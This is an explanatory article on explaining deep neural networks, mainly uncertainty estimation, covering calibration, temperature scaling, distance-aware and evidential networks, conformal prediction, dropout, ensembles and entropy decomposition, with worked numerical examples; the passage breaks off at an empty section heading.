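# Uncertainty estimation, attribution and activation maximisation as explanations of deep neural networks

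## Three questions to ask of a neural network

Uncertainty estimation, attribution and activation maximisation are three families of methods for explaining a trained deep neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image and speech recognition. An uncertainty estimate measures how far a user can rely on one prediction. An attribution method scores each part of one input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by how much it contributes to the output. Activation maximisation constructs an artificial input that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. All three appear in reviews of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the behaviour of such programs understandable to people, although researchers disagree about whether uncertainty estimation belongs in the field.

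*Comprehensive Survey of Recent Drug Discovery Using Deep Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2021) points out that a neural network's parameters are fixed and its operations are open to inspection, but people treat it as a black box because they find the process so hard to interpret. The practical worry is that a network may score well in tests for bad reasons. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), whose tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* supplies much of the field's vocabulary, want to check that high accuracy comes from a proper representation of the problem rather than from artefacts in the data, such as a copyright tag that appears on the pictures of horses.

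### From input to probabilities

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and outputs one number for each class. Layers of simple units, also called neurons, connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its own weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear function, any number of layers would compute only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

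Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The grid of results is a feature map. Take a single row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 and a filter with weights (−1, 1). The feature map is 0, 1, 0, which peaks where dark turns to light, so this filter detects edges. The first layer of AlexNet, an influential image classifier, has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, notes that when these filters are displayed as small pictures, they show recognisable edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours. In the next layer, the weights act on feature maps instead of pixels and are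 unreadable as pictures, so researchers needed more sophisticated methods.

The last layer produces a raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ the probability that the network assigns to it. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now leave the cat logit at 2 and lower the other two to −1 and −2. The cat probability climbs to 0.94, although the score for cat has not moved. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ran into this when they searched for images typical of a class: a search that maximises the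 probability can succeed by suppressing the rival classes, so they maximised the logit. Whether one explains a logit or a probability therefore makes a difference to the explanation.

Users read a softmax probability as a statement of confidence, but the softmax formula does not guarantee calibration. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match the share of its answers that are correct.

### Two uses of the gradient

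A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that an output depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights. The training program measures the error on labelled examples, computes this gradient, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the input.

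Explanation methods often run the same algorithm, but they hold the trained weights fixed and differentiate a logit with respect to the input. For a linear score such as 3·x1 − 2·x2, this input gradient is the list of weights, (3, −2), at every input. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input because of the ReLUs. In the rule that Simonyan and colleagues give, each ReLU passes a slope through unchanged where the number entering it is above zero, and sets the slope to zero elsewhere.

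A network with two inputs is enough to show what follows from that rule. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) drew one in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT. It has a single hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and its output is 1 − h. Written out in full,

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

For inputs that are not negative, the function adds them and stops at 1, so call it the capped-sum network. Its values at three points are:

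- f(0, 0) = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0
- f(1, 0) = 1 − ReLU(0) = 1
- f(1, 1) = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1

When the inputs sum to less than 1, the ReLU is active and the input gradient is (1, 1), so raising either input slightly raises the output by the same amount. When the sum exceeds 1, the ReLU is inactive and the gradient is (0, 0). The function has a corner where the sum is exactly 1, as at (1, 0), so the gradient is undefined there, but the rule above returns zero.

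### The three questions

Suppose the capped-sum network receives the input (1, 1) and returns 1. A user might ask how far to rely on that answer. If the training examples were only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the plain sum x1 + x2 would fit all three just as well, but it gives 2 at (1, 1). The user can't tell from the output 1 that the two models disagree there. Doubt about which model is right is epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) illustrates both with a coin. More tosses give a more precise estimate of the coin's bias but don't make the next toss predictable.

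The user might also ask which parts of the input produced the answer. By symmetry, x1 and x2 each deserve half the credit for the rise from 0 to 1. But the input gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both, so if we read it as a measure of importance, neither input mattered. Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation and devised their example to show it.

The third question is which input would give the highest score. In this example there is no single answer, because every pair that sums to 1 or more does equally well, such as (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (40, 2). A search will return one of these pairs, depending on where it starts and on any preference built into it. Real image classes have a milder form of the same problem. Montavon and colleagues call the input that such a search finds a prototype, and they warn that one prototype may not fully represent what the network has learned about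 a class.

The methods that answer these questions differ in what a user must supply and in what comes back.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | One input or the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | A trained network, or several, and one input | A number for the prediction | One input |
| Attribution | A trained network, one input and a chosen output; often also a baseline (a reference input, such as a black image) | A score for each input feature | One input |
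| Activation maximisation | A trained network and a chosen logit or unit | A synthetic input | The whole model, apart from any given input |

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An uncertainty estimate expresses the network's uncertainty about that photograph as one number. Attribution produces a score for each of the 150,528 numbers, and software usually merges these into one score per pixel and draws them as a heatmap. Activation maximisation also produces 150,528 numbers, but they form a new, synthetic image.

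The last column of the table marks a distinction that appears throughout the literature under several names. *Drug discovery with explainable artificial intelligence* (Jiménez-Luna, Grisoni and Schneider, 2020) separates local explanations, which concern individual predictions, from global ones, which summarise the model. Montavon and colleagues reserve "explanation" for the features of one example that contributed to a decision, and use "interpretation" for the translation of an abstract concept, such as a class, into something a person can look at. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on activation maximisation, distinguishes its own subject, which is what a network or a part of one responds to, from attribution, which concerns the part of an example that is responsible for a response.

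Montavon and colleagues consider moving gradually from the global question to the local one. They start with the search for an input x that maximises the probability of a class, and add a penalty η‖x − x₀‖² for moving away from a particular photograph x₀. As η grows, the result gets closer to x₀ until it is x₀ itself, which is perfectly local but uninformative. To learn about x₀, one has to ask instead which of its features make it an example of the class, which is the question for attribution.

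### Is uncertainty an explanation?

Attribution and activation maximisation are undisputed parts of XAI, but sources differ on whether uncertainty estimation belongs to it.

In drug discovery, where acting on a wrong prediction wastes time and money, several researchers treat uncertainty estimation as part of explainable AI (XAI). In a 2020 review, Jiménez-Luna and colleagues sort XAI into five families, including uncertainty estimation and feature attribution, and describe uncertainty estimation as "another approach to model interpretation". They reason that a chemist wants to know how reliable an answer is, as well as how the system reached it and why it is acceptable. Kim and colleagues note that "explainable" has many definitions and name uncertainty estimation and interpretation as two of the most common. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property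 Prediction* (2021) includes "explaining how reliable a prediction is" among the uses of XAI. These three sources are not independent, since Kim and colleagues refer readers to the 2020 review for an account of the subject, and the molecular-property paper cites later work by that review's first author.

Other papers in the same field describe explanation in ways that don't fit an uncertainty score well. *From Generative Molecular Design to Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* says that XAI helps to rationalise how models arrive at their predictions, and it covers attribution, decision rules, counterfactuals (which show what change to the input would have altered the result) and contrastive explanations. *Machine-Learning-Driven Molecular Design and Structure–Property–Performance Relationships in Pharmaceutical Chemistry* says that a chemist needs to know why a change in a molecule's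 structure improves its solubility, not just a numerical prediction.

The strictest usage of "explanation" comes from medicine. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) hold that to explain is to give the causes of what one observes, in a form people can follow. An uncertainty score alone does not do this. A classifier might be evenly split between cat and dog both for a blurred photograph of a cat and for a sharp photograph of a fox, an animal absent from its training data. The score would be the same, but the first case calls for a better camera and the second for new training data, perhaps a new class. Splitting the score into aleatoric and epistemic parts would help to tell the cases apart, but would still not identify the blur or the fox as the cause. Attribution also has difficulty meeting the causal standard.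 Holzinger and colleagues grant that highlighting the decision-relevant parts of an input is explainability in a technical sense, but they treat a person's causal understanding as a further achievement.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how explaining a model's uncertainty can help a doctor identify missing information. The model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The overall uncertainty was 0.916, which was useful only as a warning. The paper's method then applied attribution to the uncertainty score instead of the prediction. It divided the score among the man's recorded features and assigned 0.48 to "Smoker", which the data recorded only as yes or no. An oncologist who saw the breakdown said that a yes or no was insufficient and that one must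 know how much the man smokes.

Some papers take intermediate positions. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) treat uncertainty as a kind of transparency, which is a looser notion than explanation. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) treats uncertainty and explanation as complementary lines of research. Sokol and colleagues argue that uncertainty is one of the foundations of explanation and that XAI methods mostly ignore it. To support this, they built a counterfactual generator that uses only uncertainty estimates, and found it highly competitive with established methods on tabular data.

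The narrower usage of "explanation" seems better for a bare uncertainty score, which can give a user reason to distrust an answer without identifying what is wrong with it. Even so, anyone explaining a prediction should also check how reliable it is. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes how widely used attribution methods ignore the model's uncertainty about its prediction, so they will produce a tidy list of reasons for what is little better than a guess, and the list may persuade a user to trust it.

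## Confidence from a single network

The simplest check on a prediction uses the largest softmax probability, which the network already produces and researchers usually call its confidence. For the logits (4, 1, 0), softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.94. If we double every logit, the network still picks the same class for every input, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its confidence in this example rises to 0.997.

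Calibration therefore has to come from training. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest possible loss would be perfectly calibrated. Real training sets are finite, and a large network can classify nearly all of its examples correctly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that training can then still lower the loss by raising the confidence. In the example above, if the top class is right, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.066 to 0.003. On new data, where some of the answers are wrong, the same increase makes the network overconfident.

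### Expected calibration error

To check calibration at one level of confidence, one would need many predictions at exactly that level. A test set rarely has them, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

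where nₘ of the n predictions fall into bin m. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.95, of which 80% are correct, and 40 with confidence 0.70, of which 65% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If 80% of the 40 less confident predictions had been correct, that group would have been underconfident, and the ECE would be 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. If all 100 predictions were then put in one bin, the two errors would partly cancel, and the ECE would be 0.05. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) warn in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased.

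A low ECE also doesn't make a confidence score useful. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) notes that a predictor can ignore its input and still be perfectly calibrated. If 70% of the pictures show cats, a program that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, does penalise such a program.

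### Temperature scaling

The most popular correction divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. At T = 2 the logits (4, 1, 0) become (2, 0.5, 0), and the top probability falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the accuracy doesn't either. Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples that the network did not train on. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence.

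Guo and colleagues showed that temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, can greatly reduce calibration error. They first found that a modern network was poorly calibrated, which was surprising because a 2005 study had found neural networks to be well calibrated on two-class tasks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an old-fashioned five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, while a much more accurate network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling reduced the larger network's ECE to 1.26%. A more flexible correction, which mixed the logits using a matrix of adjustable numbers, raised it to 25.49% because it had so many numbers to adjust that it overfitted the held-out examples.

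Guo and colleagues found that calibration tended to be worse in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with a lighter penalty on large weights, though they did not claim to have shown that these factors cause poor calibration. They also assumed that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the data the network will be used on. Much of the later work concerns what happens when the two distributions differ.

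### What has changed since 2017

Some newer image classifiers depart from the trend. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, including the Vision Transformer, which has no convolutional layers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that a later generation was underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, whereas the networks tested in 2017 were overconfident. One of the later models, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. Users therefore have to measure a network's calibration, because they can't infer it from the network's size or age.

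Corrupting the photographs, for example by blurring them, usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. In an underconfident network this brings the two closer together, and Hekler and colleagues saw the ECE of the newer models fall as the corruption got worse. But a temperature chosen on clean photographs then corrects for underconfidence that is no longer there. At the most severe level of corruption, temperature scaling raised the ECE of one model, EVA, by 0.034.

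Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied more realistic changes, such as a new scanner in mammography. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For a single network, adding a few images unrelated to the task to the recalibration data improved calibration under shift the most. However, improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data.

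Language models raise a further problem, because the probability of a string of words differs from the probability that an answer is right. "Paris" and "It's Paris", for example, are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples many answers to each question, groups them by meaning, and uses the share of the largest group as the confidence. By this measure, base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated. The proposed explanation is that pretraining tends to find easy ways to lower the loss, and correcting miscalibration is one of them. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, moving some probability away from its most likely answer would lower the loss. To make this correction, the model needs some estimate of its answer before it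 starts writing, which is hard when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. As this theory predicts, chain-of-thought reasoning broke the calibration, and so did instruction tuning by reinforcement learning. On mathematics, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports ECE above 0.3 for every base model it covers, and finds that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes overconfidence worse.

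People can also ask a chatbot how sure it is, but its reply is generated text, not a softmax probability. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models were overconfident on average, mostly on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) covers 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found more extreme overconfidence when they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. On the 87 valid problems its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or about 10%. The estimates were still a fairly useful guide to which problems to try first, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly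 chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier has a problem that no temperature can remove. As long as the same ReLUs stay active, each logit is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network thus divides the space of inputs into regions, with one linear formula per logit in each. There are finitely many regions, and they are convex, so a straight line can't leave one and come back to it. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, it must eventually enter a last region and stay there. In that region the logit of class k is

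zₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. Every logit is now a straight line in α. Unless the two steepest lines have the same slope, one class pulls further and further ahead, and softmax turns the widening gap into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes, with slopes 0.5 and 0.2 and no constants. The confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3α)), which is 0.57 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 30. A temperature of 2 halves both slopes, so the confidence still reaches 0.95, but at α = 20.

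The capped-sum network is an exception. If its output were the logit of one class and the other class's logit were fixed at 0, the confidence would stop at 0.73 however large the two inputs became, because the output stops at 1. The theorem excludes regions where two classes have identical weights, as they do here, and Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network is very unlikely to have such regions.

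Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect still matters in practice by multiplying images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. Unfamiliar photographs also received high confidence without any scaling. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 0.80 on house numbers, compared with 0.95 on its own test images.

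A network can therefore be well calibrated on average and still mislead systematically. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, observe that even after calibration, softmax probabilities are often too high far from the training data and too low near it. They add that standard recalibration can't change which inputs rank as more uncertain than others. For temperature scaling, this is strictly true only with two classes. With three classes, the logits (2, 0, 0) and (1.2, 0, −10) give confidences of 0.79 and 0.77, but at T = 2 they give 0.58 and 0.64, which reverses their order. This reversal doesn't fix the problem, though, because it doesn't depend on how far the inputs are from the training data.

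### Networks that measure distance

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes, so it can be high even when the input is far from everything in the training set. Distance-aware networks reduce confidence as an input moves away from the training data. They measure distance between features, the numbers in a late hidden layer, because distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity.

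van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced a method called DUQ, which removes the softmax layer. Each class has a centroid, a typical point in feature space that the training program updates as it goes. The score for class c is

K_c = exp(−d_c² / 2σ²)

where d_c is the (scaled) distance from the input's features to the centroid and σ sets how quickly the score fades. At a distance of σ the score is 0.61, and at 3σ it is 0.01. Softmax has to divide a total of 1 among the classes. DUQ's scores don't have to add up to anything, so all of them can be close to zero for an unfamiliar input.

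This works only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs different features from familiar ones. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that, since a network can separate cats from dogs while giving a fox the same features as a dog. van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse. To prevent it, they add a penalty that keeps the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input close to length 1, so that the scores can't become flat. They found the penalty essential in experiments but call their explanation of why it works speculative, because the features could still collapse in directions perpendicular to the gradient.

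Their paper also gives an example of a deeper difficulty, which is that the training labels can't determine which distances matter. Suppose the correct class depends on x1 alone, both inputs are normally close to zero, and the network receives (1, 1000). The network should flag the value of x2 if it is an alarming medical measurement, but ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases. Forcing a network to remain sensitive to everything can also make accurate classification harder.

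SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes two changes to a network. The first limits the size of the weights in each layer (spectral normalisation), so that the distance between two inputs' features stays within fixed multiples of a meaningful distance between the inputs. The second replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance rises towards a maximum as an input moves away from all the training examples. In tests on images and on requests to a chatbot, SNGP was competitive with ensembles and needed about as much computation as running one network. The guarantee for the features again depends on having a sensible measure of distance between inputs, such as two sentences.

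A third method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), keeps the softmax layer. After training, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, and treats an input as unfamiliar if its features fall where the training data are sparse. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rate DUQ and DDU among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, neither can be added to just any finished network. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that both need changes to the model and that DUQ can be hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until its gradient penalty was replaced with spectral normalisation, and that DDU was more stable.

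### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to express in its output how much it has to go on. Instead of one set of class probabilities, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads belief over many possible sets of probabilities. In the usual version, the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class. Adding 1 gives the parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1, and with K classes and S = Σₖ αₖ,

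pₖ = αₖ / S and uncertainty = K / S.

With three classes and no evidence, every probability is 1/3 and the uncertainty is 1. With 30 units of evidence for each class, every probability is still 1/3, but the uncertainty is 0.03. The first output would suit a picture of an unfamiliar animal, such as the fox, and the second would suit an ambiguous picture, such as the blurred cat.

Training labels give the right class but not the right amount of evidence. One common loss averages −log p over the Dirichlet distribution. For a fair coin, the expected loss is 1.00 with parameters (1, 1), meaning no evidence, and 0.72 with (10, 10). It approaches 0.69 as the evidence grows without limit. Minimising this loss therefore pushes the evidence up, however few tosses are in the training data. Designers add a penalty to limit the evidence, but the reported uncertainty then depends partly on the penalty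 strength they choose. The labels also do not determine what the network should output far from the data.

Tests support the criticism. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet using the same type of network. In one test, which withheld the predictions each method rated most uncertain, two evidential methods did consistently worse than the plain network's own uncertainty. They were also among the worst at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the task for which a separate measure of evidence should help most.

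### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the network unchanged and returns a set of classes, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It needs fresh labelled examples. Each example gets a score that is high when the network does badly, such as 1 minus the probability of the correct class. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

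If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes each class with a probability of at least 0.2. Probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse give the set {cat, dog}. If cat has a probability of 0.94, the set is {cat}.

The guarantee holds if the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new input's correct class is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee applies to any network, even one whose probabilities are not calibrated, but a poor network produces larger sets.

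That 90% is an average over new inputs and over the possible draws of the 99 examples. If nine photographs in ten show daylight scenes and the rest were taken at night, sets that contain the right class for every daylight photograph and for no night photograph achieve exactly 90%. With enough labelled night photographs, one could calculate a separate threshold for them and obtain a guarantee for that group. This approach can't give a guarantee for a single new photograph, because there are no labelled examples of it. Exchangeability also fails when the new inputs come from a different distribution than the 99 examples. If the network assigns 99.9% confidence to an image of scaled-up noise, that image gets a set with just one class, as a clear photograph of a cat would.

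## Uncertainty from disagreement between networks

The methods in the last section use one set of trained weights and don't compare it with others that would fit the data equally well. For example, the capped sum and the plain sum x1 + x2 fit the same three training points, but at (1, 1) the capped sum gives 1 and the plain sum gives 2, a disagreement that can be seen only with both models.

Bayesian statistics turns this comparison into a rule. Every possible setting w of the weights starts with a prior probability. We multiply it by the probability that w assigns to the training labels and rescale the results so that they total 1. This gives the posterior p(w | D), where D is the training data. The prediction for a new input x is the average over all networks, weighted by the posterior:

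p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

If the posterior gave the capped sum and the plain sum a probability of one half each, the average prediction at (1, 1) would be 1.5 and the variance between the models would be 0.25. At (1, 0) both models predict 1, so the variance is zero.

With two candidate models the average is a short sum, but a real network's weights can take infinitely many values. A grid with ten values per weight would need 10¹⁰⁰ combinations for a hundred weights, and image classifiers have millions. The nonlinear units rule out an exact formula, and the rescaling constant in the posterior is another integral over all the weights. Long random walks through the space of weights can approximate the posterior well, but Gillis and Trappenberg say they require a great deal of computation and are hard to scale. They add that approximations requiring less computation often give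 substantially different results.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random fraction of the hidden units to zero at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Software normally switches dropout off for predictions. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network many times, with different units missing each time. The average output is the prediction, and the spread estimates the uncertainty. They showed that this amounts to approximating the posterior by the trained weights multiplied by random zeros and ones.

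The method needs only one training run, but each prediction takes many forward passes, often dozens. A drawback is that the spread depends on which units are active and on the dropout rate. The capped-sum network shows the problem, although it is too small for dropout to be used on it in practice. Its output is 1 − h, where h is the single hidden unit. At (1, 1), h is already zero, so dropping it changes nothing. Every pass returns 1 and the measured uncertainty is zero, even though the plain sum gives a different output there. At the training point (0, 0), h is 1. With a dropout rate of 0.5, software doubles the surviving units to keep the average the same, so half the passes return −1 and half return 1, a variance of 1. With a rate of 0.1, the variance is 0.11.

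In a large network the passes differ in more varied ways, but they all use thinned copies of one trained network. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

### Deep ensembles

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the simpler method of training several networks from different random starting weights and averaging their softmax outputs. Each network usually sees the whole training set, and nothing is random at prediction time. Using five networks is common, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Five networks need five times the training, storage and computation of one, which can be prohibitive for a large model.

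Fort and colleagues (2020) proposed that ensembles do well because their networks make different mistakes. The training loss, as a function of the weights, has many separate valleys. Networks with different starting weights end up in different valleys, whereas dropout and most Bayesian approximations explore only one. Methods that approximate an ensemble with fewer computing resources tend to lose this variety. In BatchEnsemble, for example, the members share one set of weights and differ only by small multiplying factors. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that these members compute nearly identical functions.

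Variety between members is still not the same as the spread of the posterior. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that in one setting, where the networks fit a fixed training set exactly, the ensemble's variance comes entirely from the random starting weights. For example, in a linear score w1·x1 + w2·x2, if x2 is zero in every training example, the gradient for w2 is always zero, so training never changes w2 from its starting value. For the input (1, 5), the members' scores differ only through 5·w2, and their variance is 25α², where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights. Doubling α quadruples the reported uncertainty, although the data are the same.

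Heiss and colleagues point out that the batch size, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights all affect how much the members disagree, but practitioners usually choose these settings without considering disagreement. Ensembles therefore need calibrating too, and a single temperature can't correct an ensemble that has too much uncertainty within its members and too little between them. Their method, JUCAL, adjusts both a temperature shared by all members and a factor that multiplies each member's distance from the mean logits.

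Suppose that two members of an ensemble favour the same class by logit gaps of 2 and 4, which gives an average confidence of 0.93. Tripling their distance from the mean changes the gaps to 0 and 6, and the confidence falls to 0.75. If both gaps are 3, the same change leaves the confidence at 0.95. On text classification, a five-member ensemble calibrated this way could outperform temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50 members.

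### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation measures how sharply a trained network's loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the loss rises steeply, the data determine a weight closely, whereas a shallow rise means that many values would fit almost as well. Approximating the loss near its minimum by a quadratic gives a bell-shaped (Gaussian) posterior around the trained weights, narrow in the steep directions and wide in the shallow ones.

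The method requires no retraining, but it needs a table of curvatures, the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of weights. Ten million weights would require 10¹⁴ entries. The last-layer version treats the earlier layers as fixed. A final layer that connects 512 features to 10 classes has 5,120 weights, so its Hessian has about 26 million entries, which is manageable. To make a prediction, the program samples last-layer weights from the Gaussian and averages the resulting probabilities, or uses a formula that approximates this average.

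This small addition limits the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. In the earlier example, the gap between two logits was 0.3α for an input scaled up by α, so the confidence approached 1 as α grew. The features also grow with α, so uncertain last-layer weights give the gap a standard deviation proportional to α. If this standard deviation is also 0.3α, about 16% of the samples give the other class the higher logit however large α becomes, and the average confidence levels off at 0.84.

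The approximation describes only one valley of the loss, and it ignores any uncertainty about the features themselves, so it can't detect feature collapse.

### Splitting the entropy

Each of these methods produces several sets of class probabilities for one input. To summarise them, researchers usually start from entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit when two classes each have probability 0.5.

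Let p_mc be the probability that member m gives to class c, and p̄_c the average over M members. The entropy of the average prediction is

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c log₂ p̄_c = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_mc log₂ p̄_c

Since log₂ p̄_c = log₂ p_mc − log₂(p_mc / p̄_c), this becomes

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_mc log₂(p_mc / p̄_c)

The first term is the average entropy of the members. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. If we pick a member at random and draw an answer from its probabilities, the mutual information is the average number of bits we learn about the answer from knowing which member we picked. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

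The split can separate cases that look identical after averaging. In each row below, two members average to (0.5, 0.5).

| Predictions of the two members | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Heiss and colleagues compare the first situation to several doctors who each say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. A common complaint about mutual information concerns cases like the third row, where the two members prefer different classes but the score is close to zero because neither has a strong preference.

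The total also doesn't show which classes are involved. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) divide the mutual information approximately among the classes. Class k receives σₖ² / (2μₖ), where μₖ is the mean of its probability across samples and σₖ² is the variance. In the third row of the table, each class gets 0.01 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.01 in natural units, and the sum, converted to bits, is again 0.03. In a test on retinal photographs, the program referred the most uncertain cases to a doctor. Ranking cases by the scores of the dangerous classes instead of by mutual information reduced a measure of missed serious disease by 34.7%.

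### Do the two terms measure what their names suggest?

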